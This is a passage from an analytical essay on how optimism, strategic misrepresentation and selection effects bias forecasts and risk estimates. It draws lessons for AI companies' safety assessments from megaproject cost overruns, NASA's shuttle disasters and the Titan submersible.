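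METR employees gave the lowest answers of any group. METR leans towards the view that knowing about the 2025 trial made their answers more accurate, but it also lists the possibility that they gave the trial too much weight. The second explanation has some support, since METR's team had expected no substantial acceleration at AI companies before it found one at Anthropic. Other evidence from METR also points to larger gains. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) used an AI model to judge 5,305 work sessions by seven employees and estimated that they finished AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, though it treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. By July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) was arguing that coding tools alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, although some of his colleagues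 disagreed.

Exaggerated reports of this kind can raise a company's risk estimate, as other forms of confidence in AI's progress do. Staff who have learned to distrust their own impressions could lower the estimate.

### From a late thesis to a dangerous model

The clinical trials remove much of the doubt about whether findings on students' essays apply to experts with billion-dollar projects. The trials' investigators were senior scientists, and they were too optimistic about projects that last for years. Buehler and colleagues also cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. *Backward planning* describes evidence of the same error in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

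The direction of the error is less consistent. Messervey's first groups overestimated their puzzle times, and observers overestimated other people's delays. Among the trial investigators, 15% put the chance of a significant benefit at 10% or lower, while 43% of the trials found one. Some of these pessimists may have had good reasons to doubt their own trials.

A more serious difficulty is that predicting a finishing date differs from estimating a risk in two ways. A student who falls behind can work at the weekend to make her forecast come true, but an engineer cannot make a finished model safer by working harder on her risk report. The student also finds out within weeks that she was wrong, while someone who underestimates a rare danger may not find out for years.

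The error could carry over through the habit of picturing a plan and leaving out what might go wrong. An engineer who estimates a safeguard's chance of failure by imagining how it should work is doing what the students did. Companies can limit this by paying other people to attack the safeguard, since an attacker's plan succeeds only if the safeguard fails.

The second way is through schedules. Suppose a company expects to finish a powerful model in ten months and its safeguards in eight. If the safeguards slip by 64%, as the theses did, they will take about 13 months. If the model is finished on time, the company will have to delay it for three months or release it without the safeguards. An estimate of the model's risk at release therefore depends on the schedule forecast, and the planning fallacy applies directly to that forecast.

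The outside view would help with such schedules and with any safety question that has come up often before. A company could list every safeguard it had confidently called sound and count those that outsiders later broke. If outsiders broke 6 of 30, its staff should start from a 20% chance that the next one will fail, however convincing the design looks. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such record, so the company would have to build its estimate from smaller questions that do.

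## Cost and schedule forecasts in megaprojects

Once a bridge or railway is built, its forecast cost can be compared with its actual cost. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies very large projects, has made such comparisons with colleagues for more than two decades. Their collection is the largest record of how forecasts for long, uncertain projects turned out. If commitment to a project makes experts too optimistic, the effect should appear in these forecasts.

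### Sixteen thousand projects

The database holds more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants, and goes back to 1910, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business. Just under half of the projects finished on budget, and about 8.5% finished both on budget and on time, according to Flyvbjerg's co-author Dan Gardner in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). In Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*, Flyvbjerg says 0.5% of projects met both targets and also delivered the promised benefits.

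Transport projects did worse on cost. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, report that 86% of them went over budget and that the average overrun was 28% after inflation. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, gives figures for several types:

| Type of project | Error in the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Rail | Cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, and attracted 51.4% less traffic |
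| Roads | Cost 20.4% more on average, and half of the traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20% |
| Dams | Took 45% longer than planned on average |
| Large IT projects | One in six was an extreme case, and these overran their budgets by 200% on average |

Errors in cost and passenger forecasts compound. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost £1 billion and carry 10 million passengers a year, or £100 per yearly passenger. If both forecasts are wrong by the average for rail, the railway costs £1.45 billion and carries 4.9 million passengers a year, or about £300 per yearly passenger.

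Extreme overruns matter more than the averages suggest, because a planner who allows for the usual overrun is still unprepared for them. Even if five out of six IT projects finished on budget, a 200% overrun on the sixth would raise the average to 33%. The company that built the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction went 80% over budget. The Sydney Opera House went 1,400% over budget.

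In a well-known 2014 estimate, Flyvbjerg put the share of projects that succeed on cost, time and benefits at one in a thousand. The estimate is rough because he multiplied three one-in-ten chances as if they were independent, when delay raises costs. The later figure of five in a thousand comes from a larger database.

The sample is not random either. Flyvbjerg's team includes every project whose data it considers reliable, and accepts that the sample probably does not represent all projects. It argues that the true record is worse, because managers with bad results have a reason to withhold them. Outsiders can't easily check this, since many of the organizations that supplied data insisted on confidentiality.

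### Which forecast to compare with the bill

The sharpest attack came from two construction researchers, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018). *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* questioned the method and conclusions of Flyvbjerg's early work, including his choice of starting point. Flyvbjerg compares the final cost with the budget at the time of the decision to build, while Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget when the builders sign the contract. If a government approves a road at £100 million, signs a contract for £125 million two years later, and finally pays £128 million, the overrun is 28% on Flyvbjerg's measure and 2.4% on theirs.

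Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the choice of baseline depends on the question. Comparing the final cost with the contract budget shows how well the builder controlled costs, while comparing it with the earlier budget shows whether the people who approved the road knew what it would cost. They add that Love's own sample supports them, since 55 of its 58 Australian projects overran even when measured from the contract.

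In some countries, though, average overruns have been much smaller. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* describes a 2004 study by James Odeck that found an average overrun of 7.9%. Dutch projects overran by 16.5% on average, but *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* traces this to the period before construction began. Once work started, most projects came in under budget.

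Sweden's results are better still. Chapman (2024), in *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance*, compared final costs with the estimates at the final decision to build. The median road project, out of 201, cost 2.7% more than estimated, and the median rail project, out of 67, cost 1.8% less. But between 2012 and 2022, 14% of road projects and 21% of rail projects overran by more than 20%. Another 26 rail projects had no usable cost estimate, and they may have been worse managed than the rest.

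Chapman also found that the estimates grew more accurate between the planning stage and the decision to start construction. So part of the disagreement between Sweden's figures and Flyvbjerg's may come from when each country makes its formal decision. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that the real commitment often comes much earlier than the formal decision, at a stage when the estimates are worse.

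AI companies have the same problem. A risk report on a finished model resembles the contract budget, because staff write it after they have tested the model. The forecast that led the company to start training came earlier, when staff knew less and had more reason to hope. A company could publish accurate reports on finished models and still have been badly wrong about the danger each time it decided to build one.

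### Optimism, lying or selection

Flyvbjerg distinguishes two human causes of overruns, optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and concluded that lying best explained the underestimates. They argued that honest mistakes would make estimates too high about as often as too low, but most of these were too low. By 2009 Flyvbjerg had softened this view, and he and two colleagues described delusion and deception as complementary explanations.

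Interviews provide the most direct evidence of lying. Martin Wachs spoke to a planner who had repeatedly raised his passenger forecast and lowered his cost forecast to please an elected official who wanted to win a federal grant. When the railway later disappointed, the official told the press that he had relied on his staff. Another planner told Flyvbjerg's team that planners often know the budget is too low but find it hard to say so, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. These interviews show that planners sometimes lie, but not how much of the average overrun comes from lying.

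Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui instead blame the complexity of the work and changes of scope, such as a city adding two stations to a railway halfway through the project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that such changes raise costs, but ask why planners fail to allow for them in project after project. That is a good reply for familiar kinds of change, but a weaker one when a later government adds something the first planners had no reason to expect. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) later argued in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy in these projects comes from flawed methods.

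A third explanation for overruns is that some cost forecasts are too low by chance, and projects with low forecasts are more likely to win funding. Projects with forecasts that are too high are less likely to be built, so those errors are more likely to stay hidden. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that governments would therefore see overruns even if forecasts were honest and right on average. The same thing happens in the earlier example of a safety team that adopts the safeguard with the highest estimate.

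To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail schemes that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, then repeatedly added random errors to create forecasts and selected the 100 schemes with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs.

| Typical size of the random error | Average overrun among the 100 chosen schemes |
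|---|---|
| 30% | About 15% |
| 50% | About 30% |

The selection effect grows with competition. When only one scheme in ten was approved and the typical error was 40%, forecasts for the approved schemes understated costs by almost 40% and overstated benefits by almost 30%. Average overruns in 21 real studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of this size.

The simulation depends on the assumed size of the honest errors, which nobody has measured for rejected schemes. It also assumes that governments choose by the ratio of benefits to costs, but some studies of Sweden and Norway found that this ratio had little influence. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer that the cost forecast, at least, nearly always matters because money is scarce. Sweden's record suggests a further limit, because its projects finished close to budget when Chapman measured them from the final decision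 to build. Any effect of selection had mostly disappeared from the estimates by then.

Eliasson and Fosgerau are careful about what follows. They say that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, because planners may well lie even though overruns do not prove it. The explanations do make different predictions about things that researchers could observe:

| Cause | The planners' private forecast | A fresh forecast by the same planners after funding is secure | Forecasts for rejected projects |
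|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism bias | As low as the public one | Still too low | Too low |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Higher than the public one | Rises quickly | Too low |
| Selection | Matches the public one | Right on average | Right on average, or too high |

The Dutch pattern fits the second and third rows better than the first, because the extra cost emerged between approval and construction and then stopped growing. But planners also learn a lot in that period, so optimists would have corrected their estimates then too. The last column is the hardest to fill in, because rejected projects have no final cost. A researcher could look for schemes that one government rejected and a later one built.

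Eliasson and Fosgerau propose another test that needs only finished projects. An excellent project would win approval even if its forecast were too pessimistic, while a mediocre one needs a forecast that is too optimistic. So if selection causes the bias, the bias should be largest among the projects that turned out worst.

### The hiding hand

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued, from a study of 11 development projects, that underestimating difficulty can be a good thing. He thought that people underestimate both the problems ahead and their own ability to solve them. Because they don't see the problems clearly, they start projects they would otherwise never begin, get into trouble, and find solutions they could not have imagined beforehand. Hirschman called this the principle of the hiding hand. Of the arguments about large projects, it comes closest to the claim that difficult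 work needs optimism.

Suppose planners expect an irrigation scheme to cost 100 and bring benefits of 120. The true cost is 150, but the engineers respond with improvements that raise the benefits to 180, for a net value of 30. If the planners had known only the true cost, they would have cancelled the scheme, but they would have built it if they had also known the true benefits. Not knowing the cost helps only because the planners also underestimate their own ingenuity, and the two errors offset each other.

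The idea was popular with people who ran projects. The head of the World Bank's economics department told Hirschman that it eased his own worry that modern appraisal methods would have stopped much of the world's existing development. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, put it more bluntly in 2013, when a transport terminal went $300 million over budget. He wrote that the first budget is really a down payment, and that the aim is to dig a hole so big that somebody has to find the money to fill it. Unlike Hirschman's planners, who are sincere, the planners Brown describes know that the first budget is too low.

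*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) tested Hirschman's principle on a much larger sample. If Hirschman was right, projects that cost more than expected should usually bring even larger unexpected benefits. This was rare, and it was common for costs to be higher than expected and benefits lower. In the irrigation example, the cost would rise to 150 and the benefits would fall to 90, for a loss of 60. Optimism explains this pattern, because an optimist expects both low costs and high benefits. Selection also explains it, because underestimating a scheme's costs or overestimating its benefits can help it win funding. Under either explanation the two errors compound, which is evidence against Hirschman's principle.

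Hirschman's evidence was also weak. He told a colleague that he deliberately emphasized unexpected successes. John Sawyer, an earlier historian who inspired him, studied 10 to 15 projects and admitted that he left out the failures. The studies of company founders had a similar weakness.

In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, a reply to three defenders of Hirschman, Flyvbjerg (2018) agreed that the hiding hand exists and denied only that it is typical. His data may make it look rarer than it is. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, points out that the database records a project's benefits as its first-year traffic or demand, so a railway that changes where people live and work over 30 years would look like a failure if its trains were half empty at first. Välilä's simulations suggest that forecast errors as large as those in the database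 do not necessarily mean the projects did more harm than good.

Planners in Sweden underestimated the benefits of new roads. For 82 roads with full data, the median forecast was a net gain of 60 kronor for every 100 invested. Chapman found that the estimated gain had risen to 160 kronor five years after the roads opened. But costs were close to budget, so the planners knew about the difficulties and started anyway. Flyvbjerg makes a similar point with the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao and the high-speed line from Paris to Lyon, both of which were finished on budget. Some worthwhile projects can win approval without a misleading forecast.

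An engineer at an AI company could apply Hirschman's reasoning to safety, expecting problems to look insoluble in advance but prove solvable once capable people have to deal with them. That may be true of many problems, and an organization that waited for a complete solution might never start. But Hirschman's argument requires time to solve problems after they appear. If an irrigation scheme runs into trouble, the engineers can work on it for another five years at the government's expense. If an AI system is dangerous enough, the trouble may arrive all at once, and its developers would have to find the solution before they knew exactly what the problem was.

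### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, the formal version of the outside view. Planners follow three steps, as *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) sets them out:

1. Find a group of similar past projects.
2. Work out how often those projects overran, and by how much.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

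Suppose the final costs of ten past roads differed from their budgets by −5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 45% and 90%. A new road has a forecast cost of £100 million, and the government uses these past results, not the new road's design, to decide how much to add. If it accepts an even chance of an overrun, it should add about 17.5%, which is halfway between the fifth and sixth results. If it wants only a one-in-ten chance, it should add 45%, because nine of the ten roads stayed within that limit. The budget is then £145 million.

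The percentage that planners add to an estimate is called an uplift. In 2004 Britain's transport department and the Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects, using distributions that Flyvbjerg had prepared with a consulting firm. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* reports that the department would need an uplift of 45% to limit the risk of an overrun to 10%. The method also widens the range of the forecast. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* explains that planners who were sure their subway would cost within 10% of the estimate would have to accept the much wider spread of cost results from past subways.

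The last step is the weak point, because planners can argue that their project is safer than the others and deserves a smaller uplift. They are sometimes right, but *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that this adjustment can reintroduce optimism unless objective evidence supports it. Planners often think their own project is unique, which gives them a reason to reject any comparison. Staff at an AI company would find that especially easy, because their newest model really does differ from earlier ones.

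There is much less evidence on the accuracy of adjusted forecasts than on the errors of ordinary ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that the method has produced better results, but two large Scottish projects show how wide the errors can still be. In 2004 consultants applied the new uplifts to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. They raised the promoters' figure of £320 million, which already included a 25% contingency, to £400 million, which should have left a 20% chance of an overrun. The city later changed the route, and the shortened line opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million. The forecast and the final cost cover different routes and use different years' prices, so the exact error is unclear, but the uplift was far too small. A new road bridge over the nearby Forth cost between 22% and 43% less than its approved budget.

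An uplift corrects the total of many forecasts more reliably than it corrects any single one. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that if a government adds the same percentage to every project's estimated cost, the ranking stays the same and the government builds the same projects. It does, however, know roughly how much money it will need. Similarly, the students who linked a new assignment to their past record made better predictions only on average.

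Eliasson and Fosgerau also show that a stricter standard makes the remaining bias larger. In the earlier example of ten companies whose systems all have a true risk of 10%, any company that passes a 3% limit has underestimated its risk at least threefold, and any company that passes a 1% limit has underestimated it at least tenfold. The stricter limit is still worth having because far fewer companies pass it, but a regulator should put less trust in a very low estimate from a company that has just passed a very strict test.

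### How far a budget resembles a danger

Megaproject forecasts show, as laboratory studies could not, that professionals can make the same kind of error for decades even though they eventually learn the results. According to Flyvbjerg, overruns have stayed about the same size throughout the 70 years with comparable data, in both private and public projects. Staff who estimate catastrophic risk get much less feedback than road planners, so experience alone is unlikely to make them accurate.

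Sweden shows that the error can be avoided. Its transport agency publishes the planned and final cost of every road and railway above a modest size, checks the benefits five years after opening, and answers to a national audit office. Chapman chose Sweden partly because it has little corruption and high trust in government, so those conditions may explain its success more than the checks do. An AI company could still copy the checks by publishing forecasts of each model's capabilities and scoring them later.

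The record of megaproject overruns provides less evidence about morale than its size suggests. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation, honest errors of around 30% produce an average overrun of 15%, because projects with underestimated costs are more likely to be chosen. If the same applied to Flyvbjerg's transport projects, selection would explain about half of their 28% average overrun, and optimism, lying and changes of plan together would explain the rest. The planners who spoke most openly said they had known the true cost, which is evidence against sincere optimism in their cases. Nobody has measured how much of the overruns comes from a team's need to believe in its project.

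The larger problem is that a budget doesn't estimate harm. Välilä notes that the database covers construction costs and probably leaves out effects on outsiders, such as pollution, so none of its results concern forecasts of danger to other people. An overrun can even be a sign that a project became safer. If engineers discover that a tunnel is passing through weak rock and pay to reinforce it, the project goes over budget, but the workers are safer than if the engineers had left the rock unreinforced to save money.

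For an AI company, the closest equivalent of a cost overrun is the extra time and money that a model's safeguards turn out to need. The megaproject record is good evidence that a company will underestimate both. Whether it then accepts the delay and expense or releases the model anyway depends on its budget, its rivals and who would bear the damage. Taxpayers usually cover the overrun on a railway, and people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from an AI catastrophe. In both cases the forecasters bear only a small part of the losses from a bad forecast, and by Brunnermeier and Parker's reasoning comforting beliefs should last longest under these conditions.

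## Risk estimates inside mission-driven organizations

Besides forecasting costs, NASA staff estimated the chance of losing a space shuttle. The shuttles then flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two were lost with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Because NASA staff believed deeply in their mission, comparing their estimates with these losses comes closer to testing whether commitment lowers estimates of danger than comparing any budget with actual costs.

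### The odds of losing a shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

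Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a failure:

| Who made the estimate | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne, which built the engines, gave a much lower risk estimate than the NASA engineers who dealt with it, as the morale argument would predict. But Rocketdyne also sold the engines, so it had a commercial reason to consider them safe. The outsider's estimate of 1 or 2 in 100 may have been too high. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, and at those odds the chance of 135 flights without such a loss is between 7% and 26%. Engineers also improved the engines over the years, which makes it harder to compare the estimate with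 the flight record.

NASA rejected an estimate of the risk from its solid-fuel boosters that was based on the record of earlier rockets. The officer in charge of launch-range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two boosters, so even a rate of 1 in 100 meant a booster failure on about one flight in 50. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". A failure in one of the first 50 boosters flown destroyed Challenger.

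Decades later, NASA's safety office recalculated the risk of the early shuttle flights using what it had since learned. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), citing a newspaper report of the study, gives the chance of disaster as 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which destroyed Challenger. By the end of the programme it was 1 in 90. If the early figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without losing a shuttle.

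So the engineers were also too optimistic, by a factor of about ten. Much of their error needs no psychological explanation. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the recalculated risk with what a detailed analysis could have shown before anyone knew what would destroy Challenger and Columbia. Just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times as high as such an analysis would have found. That puts the best available estimate at about 1 in 50:

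| Estimate for the 25th flight | Chance of losing the shuttle |
|---|---|
| NASA managers at the time | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| A thorough analysis without hindsight | About 1 in 50 |
| NASA's recalculation in 2011 | About 1 in 10 |

Unrecognized dangers account for a factor of five in each gap. The remaining factor is about two for the engineers and 2,000 for the managers. Morale, chance or rounding could explain the engineers' factor of two.

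A shuttle programme manager said in 2011 that "there was no way to know at the time" that the risk was 1 in 10. He was right about that figure, but Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett show that one early analysis had put the risk at 1 in 35, while another had put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

The same kind of error appears in other new technologies. The first Soviet rockets of the Soyuz family were about ten times as likely to fail as their known risks implied, and the early American Atlas rockets about three times. There was almost no gap for the Delta rocket, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket. For nuclear power, the first full modern risk study predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation, but three have occurred in about 15,000. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely,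 2018) attributes the gap for rockets to models that usually describe a mature vehicle, from which testing and early flights have already removed many faults. An AI company that estimates the danger of a new kind of model from the failures it knows about should expect its estimate to be too low by a similar multiple, even if its staff are pessimistic.

The managers' figure is harder to explain. Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, which would be strategic misrepresentation, or sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. He did not choose between these explanations. The figure itself is also uncertain, since a NASA director told the Los Angeles Times (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*) that the agency's estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000.

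Bénabou's model of groupthink predicts that managers' denial will spread to workers. It apparently did not at NASA, where the engineers' risk estimate was about 1,000 times higher than the managers'. However, Feynman interviewed the engineers after the accident, when a high estimate had become easier to believe and to admit. Nobody has a full set of their private estimates from the year before the accident.

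### Normalization of deviance

Past success was very weak evidence for the low estimates. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it was almost 100%. The 24 successes therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3.

NASA staff also treated near misses as successes. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. On several flights it did, and it eroded some of the rings, once a third of the way through the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that engineers use a safety factor to allow for unexpected loads on a structure that is working as designed. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through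 under normal traffic, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

The rules for the engines' turbine blades loosened in a similar way. Under the original rule, engineers could approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. Then cracks appeared after 1,375 seconds at full power, and the engineers set the limit at that time. Later tests found cracks as early as 1,150 seconds. Some staff also argued that a crack was not a failure as long as the blade did not break. Feynman thought engineers could not meet the original standards fast enough to keep to the launch schedule, so people found logical-sounding reasons to change them.

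The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the normalization of deviance. She had expected to find managers who broke the rules because of pressure to launch, and found that they had mostly followed them. It works in a cycle:

1. A part behaves in a way that its designers did not expect.
2. Engineers investigate and conclude that the risk is acceptable.
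3. The shuttle flies and returns safely.
4. The unexpected behaviour becomes the new normal, and the next review measures further problems against it.

When an organization loosens a safety standard in small steps, each step looks reasonable to the people who take it, and only someone who compares the latest standard with the original sees the total change. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. But the engineers and managers had accepted O-ring damage in earlier reviews, and the data on cold were incomplete. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

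In Vaughan's account, unlike the morale argument, nobody needs the danger to be small. A newcomer with no stake in the shuttle who learned about O-rings from NASA's own records would also have concluded that some erosion was normal. If morale lowers estimates, they should be too low from the start, and lowest among the most committed staff. If deviance becomes normal, estimates should start out cautious and fall with each success, however committed the staff are. The turbine-blade rules fit the second pattern. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 does not obviously fit either, because it was far lower than any record of flights could justify.

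The need for hope and drifting standards also require different remedies. A team that needs hope should have outsiders check its estimates, but outsiders who rely on the team's records may accept the same drifting standards. To prevent drift, an organization has to write down what would count as a failure before it sees the results, and keep the original version where reviewers can find it.

One part of NASA did something close to this. Programmers checked the shuttle's flight software line by line, then in larger pieces, and an independent group then tried to break it as a suspicious customer would. NASA treated any error this group found as serious, and Feynman reports that the group found only about six. He saw none of the self-deception he had found among those responsible for the boosters and engines. The software staff worked for the same agency, on the same vehicle and schedule, so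 they were probably just as committed to the mission. This small comparison is evidence that checking procedures matter more than how strongly people believe in the project. However, the software was easier to test because testers can run a program thousands of times on the ground.

### Columbia and the problem of culture

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Two weeks later, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and destroyed the shuttle.

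The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and organization had contributed as much to the accident as the foam strike. It described the safety culture as complacent and dominated by "unjustified optimism", and found that staff relied on past success instead of testing to learn why parts misbehaved. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that safety staff had mostly stayed silent. During the flight, the team of engineers assessing the strike had a vague mandate and little direct contact with the managers making the decisions.

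Of the findings about NASA, these come closest to showing that the problem was structural, meaning that it would return even with different staff. Seventeen years after Challenger, when many of the key people had changed, the board found similar failures. It said that culture can outlast reorganizations and changes of personnel.

Morale has little part in the board's explanation of this culture, however. The board lists the compromises NASA made to win approval for the shuttle, years of tight budgets, schedule pressure, and a habit of treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one. After Challenger, the presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office, but safety staff at its field centers still received most of their funds from the programmes they were supposed to check. Government auditors criticized this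 in 1990, and it was still true in 2003. A safety officer funded this way might see a danger clearly but have good reason to say little about it.

A 2002 task force had suggested that NASA require three "keys" to approve a launch, with an independent safety body holding one of them. The board thought this arrangement was imperfect but agreed that somebody independent must have the power to stop a flight. An AI company that brings in outside reviewers without giving them that power has adopted only part of this idea.

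NASA learned little from shuttle flights that went well. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the shuttle became hardly any safer over its first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main sources of risk. Most of the improvement came after the accidents. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett add that the total risk of losing a shuttle rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, after NASA followed a safety regulator's directive and stopped using Freon to apply the foam.

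### A culture of optimism and its value

Only one official NASA review directly addresses whether optimism is necessary. *NASA's Challenges to Meeting Cost, Schedule, and Performance Goals* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2012) drew on interviews with 85 people, including current and former heads of the agency. It found a culture of optimism at every level, which it described as both essential to building spacecraft that nobody has built before and a cause of unrealistic budgets and schedules. NASA's chief engineer agreed that the agency needed this optimism.

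The Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, shows both effects. Its senior managers came from a project that had just landed two rovers on Mars. Officials told the inspector general that this success led managers to accept cost estimates that were too low and to give less weight to independent reviewers who said the project needed more money and time. Development costs rose from $969 million to $1.77 billion, and the launch was two years late. Curiosity still landed safely and worked, which suggests that people can be too optimistic about cost while remaining careful about technical failure.

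The inspector general's report contains evidence for all four causes of a low estimate:

- Morale: many interviewees said that managers hesitate to admit that they cannot overcome a technical problem with the money they have.
- Selection: one project manager said of NASA, "we hire starry-eyed people".
- Strategic misrepresentation: staff spoke of "Hubble Psychology", the expectation that a project that overspends will get more money and that success will make everyone forget the bill. The Hubble telescope cost about $1.2 billion instead of $200 million, and people now see it as a national treasure.
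- Ordinary error: the technology was new, so managers had few past projects to compare it with.

Nearly three-quarters of interviewees also named unstable funding as one of the biggest problems, which they could not have avoided by being more realistic. As with other megaproject overruns, it is unclear from the report how much of the total each cause explains.

The evidence that optimism is essential is weaker than the report's wording suggests. It consists of opinions from people who had succeeded in an optimistic organization, with no comparison to a pessimistic team. Every project manager the inspector general's staff interviewed called their project a success, regardless of its cost. The review was also about money and time, and did not examine whether optimism lowers estimates of danger.

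### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who had founded OceanGate, the company that built it. Titan's hull was a carbon fibre cylinder, while most deep-diving craft have hulls of steel or titanium. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the deaths preventable.

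Several people who knew the craft or the industry had objected years earlier:

| Who objected | What they said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| David Lochridge, director of marine operations (January 2018) | Listed 26 parts that needed attention, and argued for more testing of the hull | Rush fired him four days after a two-hour meeting. |
| More than 20 submersible professionals (March 2018) | Warned in a letter that the company's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe | Rush phoned to complain about the letter and continued. |
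| The owner of another submersible (April 2019) | Heard cracks like gunshots on a test dive and suspected a flaw in the hull | Rush planned up to five more dives to gather data. |
| OceanGate's director of engineering (spring 2019) | Refused to approve dives to the Titanic | Rush scheduled more tests. Staff then found a crack in the hull, and the director lost his job soon afterwards. |

Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency that OceanGate had fired him for raising safety concerns. OceanGate sued him. The agency had a backlog and never began its investigation, and Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December 2018, citing the emotional toll. The director of engineering told investigators that Rush had said someone had to take the blame for the cracked hull and it would not be Rush. OceanGate replaced that hull with a new carbon fibre one, which later imploded.

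Rush seems to have believed that Titan was safe enough. He took the first hull to 3,939 metres alone in December 2018, and he died piloting the second. This is stronger evidence of belief than the mortgage managers' home purchases at the peak of the bubble, because Rush staked his life, but it doesn't rule out that he knew the risk was high and accepted it. The Coast Guard also found that he had made sustained efforts to present Titan as indestructible, and that OceanGate had claimed a tonnage of 26 for a craft that probably measured about 4, which helped him get a captain's licence. He could have misled officials and still sincerely believed that Titan was safe.

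He also took surviving a dive as proof that the hull was safe. On the solo dive, each of the hull's acoustic sensors recorded 153 events, and the company announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that OceanGate did not know how many dives to the Titanic the hull could withstand. The company collected data on strain in the hull after each dive but analysed them inconsistently. Vaughan's cycle fits much of this. The one large difference is that engineers and managers at NASA had agreed in formal reviews to accept the damaged O-rings, while OceanGate removed senior staff who refused to agree.

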